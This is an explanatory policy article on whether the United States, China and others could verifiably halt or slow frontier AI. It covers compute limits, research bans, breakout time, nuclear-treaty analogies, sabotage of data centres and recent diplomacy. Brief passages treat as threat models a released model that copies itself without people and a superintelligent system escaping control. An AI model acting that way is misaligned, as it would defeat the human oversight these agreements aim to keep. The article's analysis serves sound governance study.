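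The largest open models need a small cluster to run, but smaller models soon match earlier large ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027.

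These comparisons are about running models, not training them. Companies trained the small models in data centres, often with help from larger models. If a halt stopped that work, the models that run on gaming cards would improve more slowly. But developers could still try to compress the best open models into smaller ones, and the small models' lag would shrink because the frontier had stopped advancing.

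Longer inference can also make an existing model more capable, though a single card might take weeks to do what a data centre could do in an hour. Barnett expects that dangerous results requiring a great deal of inference may be possible only on clusters large enough for governments to monitor. Monitoring those clusters would not protect against a released model that is dangerous after a few minutes on one card.

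### Which losses of control can governments reverse?

*The Closing Window* rates how reversible these threats and others are. Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new production spreads beyond tracking | Owners defeat the monitoring |
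| Training limits | Better training methods; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Someone creates one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

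The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the political ones are especially uncertain. Barnett rates refusal to allow inspections as reversible, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deeply distrusting each other. But a refusal lasting a few years could give someone time to create a dangerous model, and that could not be undone.

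According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen developments could lead directly to such a model. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training.

Barnett recommends some measures that would impose little burden today. Chip companies could rent computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware in large data centres. Governments could also require AI companies to report the share of their research that AI systems do, since that may be the earliest sign that methods are about to improve faster.

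### Restricting research

If better methods undermine a compute limit, governments could try to stop people from developing them. MIRI's draft would do this, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt can't succeed without it. The paper's guess is that a credible criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, because investors would leave and most researchers would obey the law.

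Even at the weaker end of that guess, research effort would fall to a tenth. If progress slowed in proportion, the number of chips needed would take 21 years instead of 2.1 to fall from 100,000 to 10,000 at the slowest estimate, and more than five years instead of seven months at the fastest. The delay would probably be shorter than this, because the few people who continued would try the most promising ideas first.

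Checking such a ban is much harder than counting chips. An experiment on eight H100s is too small to detect from outside, and someone can memorise a good idea and take it abroad. The main advantage for inspectors is that few people have the necessary skills, thousands or tens of thousands by the paper's estimate.

It lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, permanent auditors inside AI companies and software that scans their code for forbidden methods. Several have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to whistleblowers since 2010, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has yet. Other ideas are weaker or more troubling, such as lie detectors, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable, and sting operations against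 researchers.

These measures would work best at known companies in cooperating countries and worst against a secret state programme, whose staff would risk prison for speaking to inspectors. They would also restrict ordinary academic work unless governments could separate research that makes AI generally more capable from research on, say, medical imaging, a boundary the paper leaves others to define.

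AI systems that can do research would make the ban even harder to enforce, because a government can't interview every copy of a model the way it can interview a few thousand scientists. But it could monitor these systems closely without invading anyone's privacy, as long as they ran on chips it knew about.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Some critics object that a pause would leave a hardware overhang, with progress arriving all at once when the pause ended. AI Impacts expects few technologies to have this problem, because most advance only through research on the technology itself. AI could be an exception if compute is the bottleneck, since chips would keep getting cheaper even if no one was training frontier models.

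The size of the jump depends on what governments stop. Suppose a pause lasts three years, the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, and better methods reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 3 each year. In the final row, a research ban is assumed to cut progress to a tenth of its normal rate.

| What governments stop | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Combined gain |
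|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 18-fold | 27-fold | About 470-fold |
| Large training runs and chip production | None | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Large training runs, chip production and most research | None | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

Halting chip production therefore answers the objection much better than halting training alone. Old chips would also wear out without being replaced. When the factories reopened, new chips would arrive over months and years, so the largest training runs would have to grow gradually.

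The 470-fold jump in the first row may be exaggerated, because companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier training. It is also smaller than the increase without a pause. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and three years at that rate would increase it 125-fold, or about 3,400-fold when better methods are included. The objection to a pause is that developers might make the 470-fold jump in a few months, with less time to notice problems.

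Governments could prevent that by raising the training limit in small steps, but only if the agreement survived. The danger is that it collapses and every company starts its largest possible run at once. Ending chip production wouldn't remove the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that already exist, and companies could switch many of them from serving customers to training within days unless governments had stored or destroyed them.

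## Would the United States and China both stop?

A halt would need both the US and Chinese governments, because the two countries' companies own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and make nearly all the leading models. If the two countries expected an agreement to collapse, each would have a reason to leave first. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, those in the race believe the winner will "rule the world" and that coming second could mean annihilation in a later war.

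### Why both might race

The table shows the United States' score for each outcome. China's scores are the same with the names swapped. If both countries stop, each scores 0. If only one stops, it scores −10 and the other scores 10, for the power that better AI would bring. If both race, each scores −5 because of the expense and the risk of war.

The figures marked "with danger" include a 20% chance that any race, even by one country, ends in a disaster in which both sides score −100. A country that races alone then scores an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

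| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 0 (0 with danger) | −10 (−28 with danger) |
| US races | 10 (−12 with danger) | −5 (−24 with danger) |

Without the danger, the United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and each scores −5, although both would prefer 0.

When the risk of disaster is included, American leaders have no reason to cheat on a joint halt, because keeping it is worth 0 to them and cheating is worth −12. On these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if they expect China to race, they still race, because racing is worth −24 and stopping alone is worth −28. Leaders who believe that disaster may also hit the winner would keep a joint halt but still be afraid to stop alone. Inspections could reduce that fear.

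Stopping alone makes sense only if two racers are clearly more dangerous than one. If the risk were 20% with one racer and 30% with two, stopping alone would score −28 and joining the race would score −33.5.

The United States is ahead of China in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A freeze at today's levels would leave it there.

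American public support doesn't solve the problem either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But josefely wrote the explainer to show supporters of a slowdown how hard it would be to arrange.

### Stopping alone

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of the common mistake of treating a proposal for a joint pause as a proposal for a unilateral one. One speaker proposes that the United States and China both pause training and keep running existing models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead. However, some people do want the United States, or a single company, to stop first.

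One estimate from 2025 was that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The best open models, most of them Chinese, still lag behind the best closed ones by roughly that long.

Catching up may now take longer than this gap suggests. American companies have much stronger models that they haven't released, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Chinese companies also train their models on the output of American ones, and they would have nothing new to copy if the frontier stopped advancing. The November rule on rented chips could slow them down too. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten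 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A pause that began now might therefore gain closer to a year than six months. The newsletter article *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could set the pace alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. That might work for a short slowdown, but the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

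In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed one-sided pauses in a post titled *Against SURA*. He used SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to mean the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if their rivals continue, and that safety-minded employees should resign.

According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander divides the possible strategies into a global pause, which he prefers, and everything else, which he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety would build up a lead, pause together just before AI became uncontrollable, and use the lead to make it safe. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he doesn't want to weaken these companies to make one slightly more likely.

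Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. Safety work takes money and time, so only a company with a lead can do much of it. If the leaders stopped, Decker expects their rivals to catch up and take more risks. An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't influence it.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a cruder call for America to win, because under both, people who consider themselves the good side would build dangerous AI as fast as they can. He applies a moral rule that Alexander used to defend, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If Chinese companies also adopted Plan C, he argues, the result would be a race.

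Alexander replied that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender merely because war is evil. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) instead compares the race to a country where drug cartels plan a coup and a militia plans to seize power first, promising to restore democracy later. If the government stops the cartels, it has no reason to reward the militia. The two analogies differ over whether a safety-minded company is defending people from a threat or adding to it. That depends on how likely the company is to keep control of what it builds.

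In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also running smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. The company defines the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and moves the staff to safety research and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

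This way, a company that stops alone loses only the time the trial takes. But a rival that expects the company to resume can wait for the trial to end, and the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is too short to be much of a test, and its rivals have continued.

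Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first and then negotiate has a similar condition. The pause would show China that the United States was serious. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the agreement that Lifland hopes for. In this scenario, written by six researchers, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers call the deal Plan A and offer it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

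Plan A would stop the rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, end secret AI research, and deliberately slow the improvement of training methods. Almost everything else would continue. People would keep using AI, companies would build more data centres, and dozens of developers around the world would catch up with the leaders. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

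Plan A is therefore much looser than MIRI's draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project treats as a version of an alternative, Plan S. Letting other developers catch up answers Salib's objection about permanent second place, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

To check compliance, the two governments would learn where all the AI chips were. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls such a deal "trustless", because neither side could break it even if it wanted to. At first, inspectors would check that the chips were only running models, not training them. Later they would also supervise permitted training. Both countries would accept what *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware.

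"Trustless" is too strong, because the AI Futures Project itself expects some chips to stay missing. Inspectors could make a large violation difficult, but each side would still have to accept some risk of a secret project.

Plan A's rule that all AI research must be public is also controversial. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter warned that somebody might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, and wanted to limit such research to people with security clearances. Another pointed out that American and Chinese officials would then both know the method, and either government could use it in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. He is open to stricter rules if there is enough political support.

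One contributor to the scenario prefers a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of compute and put less effort into controlling research, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is plausible if large experiments matter as much to progress as some researchers believe, but building fewer new data centres would reduce the growth that makes Plan A attractive to governments.

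Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs.

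### How much warning would a violation give?

An agreement may fail, so its members need time to respond. Breakout time is the time between a violation and the first dangerous AI system. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country needs to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Under the deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

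A limit on AI can work the same way. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 1,000 times as much compute to train as the best permitted model, and that better methods reduce the requirement tenfold a year. A violator with no extra chips would need

log 1,000 ÷ log 10 = 3 years.

A violator who could immediately use ten times as many chips as the agreement allows would need a year less. The table gives the results for other limits, not counting the final training run.

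| Compute for a dangerous system, relative to the best permitted model | Breakout time with no extra chips | Breakout time with ten times as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 2 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10 times | 1 year | None |

A strict limit on training lengthens the breakout time because the violator has further to go. The effect may be larger than the table shows, since a weaker permitted model also helps less with the research. A strict limit on chips also lengthens the breakout time, as does storing or destroying the chips instead of only switching them off.

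The breakout time has to be longer than the time needed to notice a violation and stop it. Under MIRI's draft, countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days, so a false entry could go unnoticed for three months even if inspectors caught it at the first opportunity. That would leave nine months for diplomacy, sanctions or force if the breakout time were a year, and three months if it were six months.

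Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so any estimate of the breakout time could be badly wrong. Even if governments ordered companies to delete their strongest private models, a violator could still start from the best open model that anyone had downloaded.

### Nuclear inspections and the START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted close inspection while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Governments could watch the exits of chip packaging plants in a similar way, although a box of chips is much easier to hide than a missile.

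The START treaties limited long-range weapons. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. They exchanged data, notified each other of movements and could each make 18 inspections a year. MIRI's proposed chip registers and notices of movement follow the same pattern.

The United States and the Soviet Union also tested their instruments together before relying on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The results helped both countries ratify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test ways of monitoring a data centre before their governments agreed on any limits.

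But a small violation matters more with AI than with nuclear weapons. If Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads under New START, the United States could still have destroyed Russia in a war, so they would have gained Russia little. A single hidden cluster might defeat the purpose of an AI agreement if one superintelligent system could give its owner overwhelming power or escape control.

AI chips are also far more numerous than missiles, and they have civilian uses that their owners want to keep. Inspectors can simply count missiles, but they would also need to check how chips are used, because the same chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Destroying a missile leaves no copy behind, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

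The nuclear agreements took a long time to negotiate and were not permanent. Talks on the first START treaty lasted from 1982 to 1991, and an AI agreement that took as long would come after Krueger expects superintelligence. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. That deal was not a treaty under American law, so he didn't need the Senate's consent. A treaty on AI would be politically harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

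### Sanctions, sabotage and attack

If a country broke an agreement or refused to join, other governments could start by restricting trade with it. Salib wants the United States to bring China into a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. China could retaliate, as it did against export controls. Denying AI chips would work well against most other countries, which can't make their own, but less well against China.

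Trade measures take months or years to work, so they are useful only if the breakout time is long. Sabotage can be quicker. The Stuxnet computer worm, which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 by changing how fast they spun. A similar attack on a data centre could damage its cooling system or quietly introduce errors into a training run. This would probably delay the project rather than end it, since the owner could repair the equipment and resume training from a saved copy of the model.

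Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, in a 2023 article for Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Countries would track every AI chip sold and be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a rogue data centre built by a state outside the agreement. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

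Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce an agreement, and later said he was not proposing a nuclear first strike. His argument follows from his belief that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. A war that killed hundreds of millions would still leave survivors. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would reach a very different conclusion from the same reasoning.

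*Superintelligence Strategy* also involves the threat of force, but it doesn't propose a halt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country close to gaining overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the rivals would fear both that the country would succeed and that it would lose control of the AI. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already exists.

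Hendrycks and his co-authors describe escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and physical attacks on data centres. To improve stability, they recommend that governments build large data centres far from cities and tell one another what would provoke each response. They also want governments to be able to inspect one another's projects, so that an ordinary project isn't mistaken for a bid for dominance.

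A strike on a single site could stop a training run there, but most of a country's chips would be elsewhere. Stopping a national programme would take many attacks, and the owner might already have copied the model to another site.

The main objection to threatening attacks on data centres is that the threats could start the war they are meant to prevent. A data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia is on the territory of a nuclear power, whose government couldn't be sure that the first attack would be the last. Nuclear deterrence depends on a visible act, the launch of a missile, but an outside government can't easily tell whether a training run is about to produce a system that gives its owner a decisive advantage. It might attack too early or wait too long. Fear of attack would also encourage countries to scatter and bury their data centres, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

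Supporters can answer that a frightened government might attack with or without a published doctrine, and that clear warnings are safer than a surprise. This is a good argument for discussing the limits in advance, but a much weaker one for relying on attacks, especially between the United States and China.

### What governments have agreed so far

The clearest existing commitment is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this with official talks about other military uses of AI.

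By September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged them to use the meeting to give safety researchers more time. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States afterwards announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These would help the two governments talk in a crisis, but they don't limit what anyone may build.

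Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

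In its own account of the November talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". It has also called for international cooperation on AI for several years, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for this. This position is compatible with a halt, but also with continuing to train better models under Chinese supervision. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. It wants the two countries to work together on developing AI as well as governing it, but its views don't commit the Chinese government.

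*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve the safety of its own AI without waiting for a joint agreement. China already regulates AI at home, so this would be easier to start than a treaty. But neither country would have to let the other check its chips, so the fear of stopping alone would remain.

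On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal isn't binding. China and the United States disagree about how large a role the UN should have, and Trump told the UN in September that he opposed global control of AI. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline.
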